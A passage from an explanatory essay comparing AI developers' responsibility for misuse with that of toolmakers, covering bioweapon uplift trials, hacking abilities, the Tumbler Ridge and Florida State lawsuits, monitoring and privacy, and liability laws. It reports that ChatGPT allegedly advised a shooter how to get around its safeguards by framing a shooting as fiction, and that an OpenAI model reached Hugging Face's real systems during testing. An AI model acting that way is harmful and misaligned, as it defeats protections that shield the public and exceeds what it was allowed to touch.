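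| Help available | Number tested | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than an internet-only group of six, earning 64 percent of the available points compared with 37 percent. These models therefore gave trained people more help than the internet did, which weakens the comparison with search engines. But no protocol was complete, and even the best had two critical failures. Progress was also uneven, since people with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day to use their 16 hours. With groups this small, one or two unusually able biologists can change the average.

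Mythos Preview alone wrote the protocol about as well as biologists did with its help. Someone who knew too little to write it might therefore get one of similar quality just by asking. They would still have to carry it out, which Anthropic noted would be hard even for experts with a perfect protocol.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use the model to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists then tested the model themselves. The typical specialist judged that it saved an expert meaningful time, and two thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable colleague. None gave it the top rating, which was for insights that only a few experts in the world could offer. They found it very good at summarizing research, but overconfident and prone to overly complicated solutions. Several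 said it helped most on topics the user knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting mistakes outside their own field.

### Two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these risks. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one if it could significantly help expert-backed groups make new weapons that would do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic compares its models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023, so the company can't excuse each new model by saying it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

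Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview hadn't reached the higher threshold. In June 2026 it made the same judgment about the model's successor, Mythos 5, but called the judgment "much less clear" than before. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached the threshold either, because the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

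These are a company's judgments about its own products. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with other organizations, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. Better tests matter more as models approach a threshold, because a small error can then change the decision.

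Anthropic treats these models as having reached the lower threshold, partly as a precaution, since no published laboratory trial has shown that a novice could make a weapon with help from one of them. But Microsoft has no reason to think that Windows could significantly help a science graduate make a known weapon, and a company that thinks its model may do so can't also claim that the model is no more dangerous than a word processor.

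### From test results to expected deaths

Even a perfect trial would measure only the change in the success rate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), who later helped to run the laboratory trial, tries to convert such results into expected deaths. The paper considers individuals and very small groups who might engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. Righetti starts with the number of people of a given type, then estimates what share could make a virus, what share of those would get past the authorities and other practical obstacles, and what share would try in a given year. The last two inputs are the chance that an attack would start an epidemic and the number of people an epidemic would kill.

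Righetti considers an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it must raise by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. It must also help people write attack plans that a panel of experts considers satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's main estimates, assuming that nobody takes new precautions.

| | Without the AI system | With it |
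|---|---|---|
| Share able to make a virus: laboratory biologists with PhDs (about 150,000 people) | 20% | 40% |
| Share able to make a virus: science and engineering graduates (about 20 million) | 1% | 11% |
| Share able to make a virus: other people (about 200 million) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

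An increase of ten percentage points among 20 million graduates means another two million people with the ability. Righetti assumes that well under one in a million of them would try in any year. The estimate also doubles the share of graduates who try, because an easier task might tempt more people. The result is about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. Harm on that scale counts as severe under OpenAI's safety rules.

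The figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for deaths with the AI system runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with excellent records reviewed the work and made their own estimates, which typically rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. Terrorists have never caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, so nobody can check the estimates against past cases. But people can use the calculation to find which assumption they disagree about. Someone who thinks that terrorists hardly ever want an epidemic can lower that number and see how the estimated deaths change.

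The models of mid-2025 apparently hadn't passed Righetti's first test, since people with models in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks slightly less often than the internet group. But the trial's margin of error allowed for a success rate as much as 2.6 times the internet group's, or about 17 percent instead of 6.6 percent, a rise of just over ten points. So such a large effect looks unlikely but isn't quite excluded, and the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza.

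If Righetti's estimates are roughly right, a developer can't dismiss a model's uplift just because most novices would still fail. When a tool has millions of potential users and the harm is a pandemic, a small change in ability can justify expensive safeguards. By the same reasoning, spreadsheet makers don't need such safeguards, because spreadsheets don't noticeably change anyone's ability to make a virus.

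### Hacking

The gap between a good answer and a successful attack is smaller in hacking than in biology. A protocol for making a virus still leaves months of laboratory work, but a program that breaks into a test system may work unchanged on a real one. Real targets can be harder because their defenders may notice the intruder and respond by locking the intruder out. Even so, tests of hacking ability are probably a better guide to the danger than written tests in biology.

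Anthropic shared its Mythos Preview model only with selected organizations, under Project Glasswing. Skeptics suspected that the company had exaggerated the model's hacking ability, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described this objection and reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding such flaws in practice.

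An attacker who knows about a flaw still has to *exploit* it to gain control of a computer, which means writing a program that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never intended. This often takes much more skill than finding the flaw. Companies publish details of flaws when they release repairs, and many customers take weeks to install the repairs. A model that is good at exploiting known flaws could therefore help attackers even if it never found a new one. A working exploit also helps defenders by showing them which flaws to fix first, but they still have to install the repairs.

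A seven-month lead is not very long. Less than three months after the restricted launch, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, launched at the same time, was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, but far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits.

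An OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems while it was being tested. That incident is stronger evidence than any test score because the systems were real. The model was working as an agent, and the comparison with operating systems is weakest for agents.

### Are the attacks new or only cheaper?

In the autumn of 2026, British, Japanese and American authorities all reported a rise in cyberattacks by people using AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but didn't think they were a new kind of attack. It also judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

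AI can still add a great deal of harm by making attacks cheaper. In the earlier hospital example, if lower costs led criminals to try twice as often, the annual damage would rise from $100 million to $200 million, even though no single attack would be more likely to succeed. But it is hard to tell from a count of attacks how many would have happened without AI, since criminals also increase their efforts for other reasons.

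This kind of uplift fits the comparison with ordinary tools most easily. Email made fraud cheaper without making individual fraudsters more cunning, and few people think its inventors were to blame. The remedy was mostly better filters and more careful users, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same for AI. Ramakrishnan's imaginary email tool is a similar case.

Email's inventors couldn't have made it block fraudulent messages, but the developer of a hosted model may be able to recognize an attack when someone has the model write a malicious program and revise it each time it fails, even if every technique is decades old. Old methods can also do new damage when people without any skill can use them. Hospitals that were safe because few criminals bothered to attack them may need much better security once an attack costs almost nothing.

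## What the maker can see and prevent

People usually deserve blame only for harm they could have foreseen and done something about. A toolmaker's blame therefore depends partly on what it can see its customers doing, whether it can stop them, and how much stopping them would burden everyone else. The table compares four makers on these points.

| Maker | Can it see the misuse? | Can it stop the misuse? | What would that cost honest users? |
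|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Rarely, because the work stays on the user's computer | Seldom, if the wrongdoer owns the computer | A great deal of privacy |
| Centrifuge | Sometimes before the sale, rarely afterward | Yes, by refusing to sell | Paperwork and delay for a few buyers |
| Hosted model | Often, because requests pass through its own computers | Often, by refusing requests or closing accounts | Little for some requests, a lot for others |
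| Open-weight model | Almost never after release | Only before release | Part or all of the model |

Microsoft would have to inspect everyone's files to catch people who commit crimes on their own Windows laptops. Apple announced a much narrower plan in 2021, under which iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. Privacy advocates warned that governments would make Apple look for other things too, and Apple dropped the plan the next year.

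A centrifuge maker also sees little after its machines leave the factory, so most of its chances to prevent misuse come before the sale, when it can investigate its few customers.

The developer of a hosted model can act against misuse both before and after it gives someone an account. It can choose who gets one, and it then receives every request, sometimes with an explanation of what the user is trying to do. It can refuse one request and answer the next, close an account, or withdraw the model. It can't always tell what a request is for, since a phishing email can look like an ordinary reminder. Still, no maker of operating systems sees this much of its customers' work, so the comparison is weakest for hosted models.

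### Open weights and operating systems

The comparison is strongest for open-weight models. Someone who downloads one can run it on a computer with no internet connection, where the developer can't see or refuse anything. In one respect the developer has even less control than Microsoft, which can at least send an update to most copies of Windows. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. (If people use the model through a hosting company, the host can see their requests, which is one reason why Narayanan and Kapoor would give monitoring duties to hosts.)

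A developer that can't see how people use a model after its release has a good excuse for failing to notice a particular crime, but a poor one for releasing the model, because it knew in advance that it wouldn't be able to see this. Similarly, a pharmacist who leaves the stock on a table in the street can't see who takes it, which may be acceptable for cough drops but not for morphine.

The developer of an open-weight model has to take nearly all its precautions before release, by testing the model, leaving dangerous material out of the training data or deciding not to publish. Leaving out data on dangerous viruses mainly inconveniences virologists, while withholding the model deprives everyone of it. Most models add little to anyone's ability to do serious harm, so leaving out data or withholding the model isn't worthwhile, and their developers can fairly compare themselves with Microsoft,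 the maker of Windows.

### Sorting users and requests

Developers of hosted models already use their control to give some people more help than others. Three programs, all concerned mainly with hacking, do this in different ways.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. This resembles the sale of centrifuges, since the maker knows each recipient. But organizations outside the group, presumably including many small hospitals and companies with weak security, got no help.

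Anthropic let anyone use Claude Fable 5 without proving who they were, but the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model based on their subject. This didn't affect a student who wanted help with an essay, while an honest security tester whose request set off the safeguards got the same weaker help as a criminal.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber addresses the tester's problem by letting people who do defensive security work verify their identity and get fuller use of the models' hacking abilities than the public gets. This makes the restriction better targeted, much as exceptions for verified scientists would improve a filter on questions about viruses. But a verified user may still intend harm, and criminals can steal accounts. Honest users also have to give up their anonymity.

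Microsoft couldn't copy these programs, because it can't sell a version of Windows that encrypts files for everyone except extortionists. The developer of an open-weight model couldn't copy them either once the weights were public. A company that runs such a program can hardly argue that users are impossible to tell apart, but it can reasonably argue that the method works better for some subjects than others. A request to write an exploit has recognizable technical content, whereas a question about when a campus is busy might come from anyone looking for parking.

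### The Florida State case

Phoenix Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT that question, among others, before the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If each of his questions looked innocent on its own, OpenAI's position was close to that of a phone company whose customers arrange crimes by phone.

But OpenAI could see more than one question. According to NPR, lawyers have entered more than 200 AI messages into evidence in the criminal case. A series of messages can reveal a plan that no single message does, though it is for the courts to decide whether these did. When Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation in April 2026, he demanded OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats, going back to March 2024. He said investigators would look at "who knew what,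 designed what, or should have done what", and admitted he was uncertain whether the company was criminally liable.

After calling ChatGPT a general-purpose tool, OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters said the company works continuously to improve safeguards that "detect harmful intent". Makers of word processors don't usually try to detect their customers' intentions. Because OpenAI does try, it is fair to ask whether it could have detected Ikner's intentions, though its efforts don't prove that it could have.

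Florida has also brought a consumer-protection suit against OpenAI. In September a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI knew much more about Jesse Van Rootselaar. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

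OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". About a dozen staff reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026).

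The ban achieved little, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account that OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found it only after the police had made her name public. O'Leary promised better detection and said that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for contacting the police, because someone planning an attack may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, she wrote, the company would have reported the first account. This doesn't prove that the old criteria were careless. People often improve a rule after it has failed, and we shouldn't discourage them by treating every improvement as an admission of fault.

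The rest is in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the province alleges Altman, the chief executive, was among those who rejected it. The province wants money for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and a court order to change how OpenAI detects and responds to threats of violence.

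Survivors make similar claims, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). They allege that the automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", and that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, was responsible for deciding whether to alert the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the original decision and rejected the suggestion that the people who make these decisions don't put safety first. Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

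If the allegations are true, OpenAI's staff had read one person's messages and concluded that she was dangerous. Cox knew much less, only that somebody was using a particular connection to copy music. A maker of operating systems would not normally have received a warning like OpenAI's, so the comparison would not help OpenAI much here.

The plaintiffs would still have to show that a report would have made a difference. British Columbia claims that a report would have prevented the shooting. But the attack came eight months after the ban, and nobody can be sure what the police would have found in June or how they would have responded.

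### OpenAI's defenses

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. It had first argued that they should be heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes a motion in which OpenAI pointed out that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun laws and schools. Other people may have had chances to prevent the attack, although their failures wouldn't excuse OpenAI's.

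The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California. They also argued that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little money (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

OpenAI then asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the exception for psychotherapists. That exception comes from a 1970s California case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and nobody warned her. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither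 it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

OpenAI is right about the license, but the reason for the exception may still apply. A therapist may be the only person who knows about a threat, because patients say things they tell nobody else. People confide in chatbots too. But a therapist has met the patient, perhaps many times, and is trained to judge which threats are serious. A reviewer at OpenAI reads messages from a stranger, some of which may be fiction. The comparison is strongest when reviewers have examined an account and believe the danger is real, as the plaintiffs allege. It would be much weaker if software alone had scanned the messages.

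The company's other main defense is that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games. ChatGPT can be a general-purpose tool and still produce protected speech, just as a printing press is a tool and the books it prints are speech. But we don't blame the maker of a press for a book, because somebody else wrote it, and Van Rootselaar didn't write ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI claims them as its own speech, it weakens the comparison with toolmakers that is supposed to distance it from the crime. It could avoid this by relying instead on users' right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it.

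The content of the answers matters because the lawsuits concern more than the failure to call the police. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that the 30 filed in early September also accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement". Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the survivors, contrasted ChatGPT with a Google search for where to buy a gun and said that the chatbot was "helping plan murders". The family in the Twitter case couldn't allege such specific help from a website's recommendations.

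The public may soon be able to examine part of this evidence. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret and ordered their release on December 8, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the judge said a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. The article also summarizes reports in the magazine *Mother Jones*, based partly on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT gave advice on how to get around its own safeguards by presenting a mass shooting as fiction, and on how to improve a homemade ammunition device.

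If the logs confirm those reports, then besides failing to pass on what it had seen, OpenAI made a product that helped someone defeat the protections the company relied on. The judge has ruled only on secrecy and hasn't decided liability.

### The privacy objection

Requiring operating system makers to report dangerous users would be hard to accept. Few people would buy a laptop if Microsoft read their diaries and reported alarming passages to the police. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and worst thoughts, so requiring AI developers to monitor those conversations could be just as intrusive.

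*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) makes this case in response to Tumbler Ridge. Geist argues that requiring a company to monitor what users say is very different from requiring it to control what its chatbot says. Police might investigate people who had done nothing wrong. The duty would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails, texts and documents in online storage.

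A calculation with invented numbers shows how serious the first problem could be. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack, and software flags 90 percent of the planners and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 90 planners and about 500,000 innocent people. If human reviewers report all 90 planners and one in a thousand of the innocent people, the police will receive about 590 names, 500 of them belonging to innocent people. But if fear of lawsuits makes the reviewers report one in ten of the innocent people, the police will receive about 50,000 innocent people's names and may struggle to find the 90 planners.

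Even in the better case, reviewers have read the private conversations of half a million innocent people. Users who know this may stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, which might have talked some of them out of violence or persuaded them to see a doctor.

The simplest reply is that OpenAI already monitors conversations. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to hurt others, and contacts the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A duty to act on what the team finds wouldn't require the company to read anything more, and would only stop it from deciding alone, under rules outsiders can't see, which threats to keep from the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, objects that just restricting access to chatbots wouldn't settle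 what companies must do once they detect alarming behavior.

Geist agrees that reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better in hindsight, and he wants companies to publish their criteria for reporting users and how many reports they make each year. If the criteria turn out to be too strict, he thinks governments should develop uniform ones. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a proper process and followed it. The plaintiffs could accept that standard and still argue that OpenAI failed it, since they allege that managers overruled the people whose job was to assess the threat.

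A duty limited to what a company already knows, though, gives the company a reason to know less. A developer that never reviewed conversations would have no reviewer's warning to ignore, so it might be safer from lawsuits than OpenAI, which at least reviewed them. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring large hosts to do some basic monitoring for the gravest threats. But this is the duty to watch that Geist fears, and it would need firm limits on what companies look for, how long they keep it and whom they tell.

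Some other precautions raise fewer privacy concerns. A model can refuse to explain how to make a bomb without anybody reading the conversation or learning the user's name. A developer can also send a request to a weaker model without involving the police. The privacy objection is therefore strong against surveillance and reporting, but it gives a developer no reason to let its model help with an attack. The comparison with operating systems tends to obscure this difference, because Windows doesn't answer questions and so can't refuse to answer them.

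### When a criminal stands in between

In nearly every case of misuse, someone other than the developer makes the final decision to do harm. Lawyers call this person an *intervening actor*, and courts sometimes rule that a deliberate crime breaks the causal link between an earlier careless act and the injury.

*Should Generative AI Have a Significant Effect on Questions of Liability*, Oh's prize-winning student essay on English law, considers a criminal who jailbreaks a model to write ransomware. English law doesn't generally require people to prevent other people's crimes, but someone who carelessly creates a source of danger can be liable if it was foreseeable that another person would set it off. Oh argues that jailbreaking is so well known that the criminal's act shouldn't break the chain of causation. He also distinguishes the developer from a search company, because a model can produce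 something new rather than only point to what others have published.

The weakness of this argument is that misuse of any popular product is foreseeable. Microsoft can foresee that some of its customers will commit fraud. If foreseeing misuse were enough to make a company responsible for it, Ng's motor manufacturers would be responsible too. A workable rule also has to consider whether the maker could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

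The first version of New York's RAISE Act had such a rule. As Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm caused by an intervening human actor unless three conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
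- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm, for example with a different design.

DLA Piper (2025) describes the same clause as a way to hold developers responsible for other people's acts. The clause could protect developers or be used against them, depending on how easily a court found the conditions satisfied.

The conditions fit the four makers fairly well. Under the third, Microsoft would usually not be responsible, because it can't reasonably stop its customers from typing fraudulent letters. The developer of a hosted model would often find it harder to avoid responsibility on that ground. For an open-weight model, a court would have to look at what the developer could have done before release. The second condition is harder to apply. Any one user may be very unlikely to carry out a catastrophic attack, while it is still fairly likely that someone among hundreds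 of millions will, and the word "probable" doesn't specify which of these likelihoods counts.

The clause is no longer in the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed the entire original article and replaced it with a new one. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confirms that the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" conditions were removed. Developers can still argue that someone else was responsible. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, as IRMI notes, so victims can't use it to sue.

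Illinois considered a much stronger liability shield in Senate Bill 3444. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms from a frontier model only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) adds that developers could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

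OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, saying the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities don't usually get to rely on their state of mind in this way. Weil, who favors strict liability, called the bill "pretty indefensible". OpenAI disowned the liability shield in May, and the AI safety law Illinois adopted in July came from a different bill.

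The shield would have applied only to disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people and wounded 27, was well below that threshold. So a developer could have faced an ordinary negligence suit over a school shooting but not over a pandemic. The Future of Life Institute's bill does almost the reverse by imposing strict liability once the harm is large enough.

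The Illinois shield would have mattered mainly to developers that hadn't taken reasonable care, because negligence law already protects those that have. One argument for the shield is that a single catastrophe could bankrupt a developer, however minor its mistake, and the fear of that might keep useful models off the market.

The bill would also have given companies a much stronger incentive to avoid learning about risks. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A company whose managers dismissed a reviewer's warning might be reckless, while one that had carelessly failed to hire any reviewers might only be negligent, and the bill would have protected it.

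## Whether it matters that few companies can build frontier models

One careful seller of a dangerous product achieves little if a hundred companies sell it, because its worst customers can go to a competitor. But if only three companies can make the product, precautions by all three reach nearly everyone who might misuse it. Some people think frontier AI is still close to the three-company case. On their view, we can ask more of AI developers than of most toolmakers because a few rich companies can prevent a lot of harm at little expense.

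Suppose each supplier has a 95 percent chance of checking its customers properly, independently of the others, and a determined criminal will find any supplier that doesn't. The chance that all of them check properly is about 86 percent with three suppliers (0.95³) and less than 1 percent with 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰). Regulators can also keep track of three companies much more easily than a hundred.

When few companies can build frontier models, one developer may be the only source of some dangerous help. That developer can't say that attackers would have got that help from a rival anyway.

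### Other concentrated industries

Plenty of ordinary toolmakers also have few competitors. Windows runs roughly two-thirds of the world's desktop and laptop computers, and Android and Apple's iOS together run nearly all smartphones. Google handles about nine in ten web searches. Illumina has long sold most of the machines that laboratories use to read DNA. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to stop it from buying a smaller rival, alleging that Illumina already had a US monopoly on the main type of these machines. Frontier AI is arguably less concentrated than these markets, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the top. If concentration alone created a duty to prevent misuse, Microsoft might have a stronger duty than OpenAI.

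Microsoft's dominance doesn't give it much power over misuse, because it can't withhold Windows only from criminals. Illumina could turn away a suspicious customer, but reading DNA isn't the hard part of making a virus, and the customer could pay another laboratory to read the DNA. Concentration therefore strengthens the case for a precaution only when the few companies control an ability that could do severe harm, that they can withhold without restricting much else, and that wrongdoers can't get elsewhere.

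### Two companies and the internet's cryptography

A recent discovery meets those conditions unusually well. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages private. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

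The companies wrote that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the government's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

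Withholding the methods harms honest people relatively little. A bank can replace the threatened cryptography without knowing how the attack works. But it has to know which systems to replace first, and the companies named no algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that Bitcoin's owners can't tell from the statement whether the flaws affect the mathematics behind their transactions. It also noted that official warnings three days earlier had seemed to conflict. The National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

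Anthropic doesn't withhold everything of this kind. In July it had published two other attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Publishing them let other cryptographers check and build on the work at little risk. So a company can sort its findings by how much damage they would do, just as it can sort requests.

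The example is about what could have happened if the companies had released these models without testing or safeguards. Nobody has accused a user of misusing them to break cryptography. Operating system makers rarely face a decision like this, because a new version of Windows doesn't usually give millions of people a new way to attack other people's systems.

The discovery also suggests that the companies' control won't last. If two laboratories found such weaknesses separately in recent months, a third may soon do the same. The joint statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is a reason to hurry the move to new cryptography, but it doesn't justify publishing the attacks before people have had time to switch.

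### How long a lead lasts

The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best hosted ones. This delay is an average over many abilities, and it could be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous ability. It also begins before a hosted model is released, because developers test powerful models internally first.

The gap in capability between the leading models and the rest can grow even if the delay between them stays constant. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024. At that pace, a model six months behind lags by almost twice as many points as it would have before. This wider gap makes the leaders' precautions more valuable while the lead lasts, without making the lead last longer.

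The companies themselves expect dangerous hacking abilities to spread soon. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. Their open letter called for collective action to secure hospitals, water plants and other critical infrastructure during this "limited window", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This resembles Toner's argument that a delay is useful mainly because it gives people time to prepare.

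Falling costs help explain why the window is short. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year, $6 in two years and less than 50 cents in three.

Those figures are for using a model, though, and a cheap hosted model is still under its developer's control. The number of developers depends more on the cost of training. CNAS, a national security think tank, earlier forecast that the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Better algorithms alone may now lower it faster than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they reduce the necessary computing power about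 sixfold a year. If a training run costs $140 million today and costs fall at that rate, matching it in two years would cost about $4 million.

The cost of staying at the frontier is meanwhile rising. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Very few companies can afford that. As CNAS predicted, this leaves a handful of companies at the frontier, while the capabilities they had a year or two earlier spread rapidly.

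Epoch AI has estimated that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although it expected their share to grow. Many other organizations could therefore train a strong model if they knew how.

### The dispute over distillation

A developer can catch up through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

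People also disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. They may be right, since Chinese companies also do their own research, and the falling cost of training helps everyone.

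If the official is right, the leading developers have more influence over the gap. They can look for customers who send enormous numbers of systematic requests and close their accounts. Refusals may help too, because a rival can't directly copy answers that a model never gives. But distillation would also make the lead depend on what developers sell, because competitors can learn much more from a hosted model offered to the public than from one that only a few trusted organizations can use, even if the developer never publishes the weights of either.

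### Which developers the state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that takes advantage of how few frontier developers there are. According to DLA Piper (2026), the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. Each defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts the heaviest duties on *large frontier developers*, which, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

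The laws concern catastrophic risks, which they define as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws exclude risks from information that is already public.

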